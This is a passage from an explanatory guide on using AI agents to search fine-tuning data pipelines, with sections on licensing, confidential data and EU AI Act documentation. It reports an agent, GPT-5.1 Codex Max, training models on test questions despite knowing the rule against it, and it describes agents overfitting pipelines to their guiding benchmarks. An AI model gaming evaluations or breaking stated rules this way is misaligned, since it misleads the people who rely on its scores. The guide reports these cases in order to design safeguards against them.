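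An agent that repeatedly receives test scores can fit the pipeline to the test. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSelection, a system that searches for a sequence of filtering and selection steps and can train and test a model 15 times. The table helps show this effect by comparing AutoSelection's average scores on the four benchmarks that guided the search with those on two sets of graph problems that didn't.

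| Target model | Guiding tests: full data | Guiding tests: random search | Guiding tests: AutoSelection | Held-out tests: full data | Held-out tests: random search | Held-out tests: AutoSelection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 17.9 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.8 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4 | 44.5 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

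AutoSelection beat both alternatives on the guiding tests for every model. On the held-out tests, it clearly beat both only for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Graph problems are a different kind of task, so its advantage would likely shrink somewhat even without overfitting.

General coding agents can run this kind of search too. Kang and colleagues had them choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000, with ten attempts per session. Claude Code's best attempts averaged 33.7 over three sessions, compared with 32.5 for the best of ten random sets and 33.3 for the best published selection method. In one typical session, only two of the ten attempts used a new kind of strategy, and most of the others adjusted how many examples to take from each source. When the researchers required the agent to adapt a published method in each attempt, it found a combination that beat the published methods with a tenth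 of their data.

Results kept improving up to 50 attempts, but some of the improvement may be luck, because a session's result is its best score so far, which can't fall.

An agent may also train on the test itself. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had agents fine-tune models on their own. The agents showed that they knew the rule against using test data. Even so, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on a data set labelled "train" that contained the questions of BFCL, a test of calling software functions.

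The manufacturer could let an agent propose pipelines, but should limit how many it tries and give it a separate set of tickets for the search. The agent shouldn't have access to the 400 comparison tickets or the final 200. Its pipeline has to pass the same ablations as one designed by a person.

### Permissions to settle before the first run

**Training on outputs.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. The company should have a lawyer read the current terms or get written confirmation from the provider, because the wording differs between providers and changes over time, even though a repair assistant for compressors probably doesn't compete with a general chatbot. Among open-weight model licences, MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict training on outputs. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows it, but if the company distributes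 the resulting model, the model's name has to begin with "Llama". Storing the model and licence version with each pair lets the team remove the affected pairs if it finds that it misread the terms.

**Confidential data.** Before sending tickets or unpublished manuals to an outside service, the manufacturer should find out how long the provider keeps them, who can read them, where it stores them and whether it trains on them. Contracts with customers and suppliers may forbid sharing their documents. If the tickets contain personal data, EU data protection law generally also requires the manufacturer to have a contract with any provider that processes the data on its behalf. Huang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using agents that run locally. The agents also never read the records, although the operators they select do.

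**Documentation under EU law.** Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document their training data and publish a summary of it. The European Commission's summary template has a section on synthetic data, where providers give information about the models that generated it. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Fine-tuning doesn't usually make a company the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for this at one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, the threshold is 1.6 × 10²³ operations, more than 40,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune it on 50,000 examples.

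Separate rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers have to document where the training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. A repair assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but one that controlled a compressor's safety functions might. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, so a company with such a system should check which date applies.
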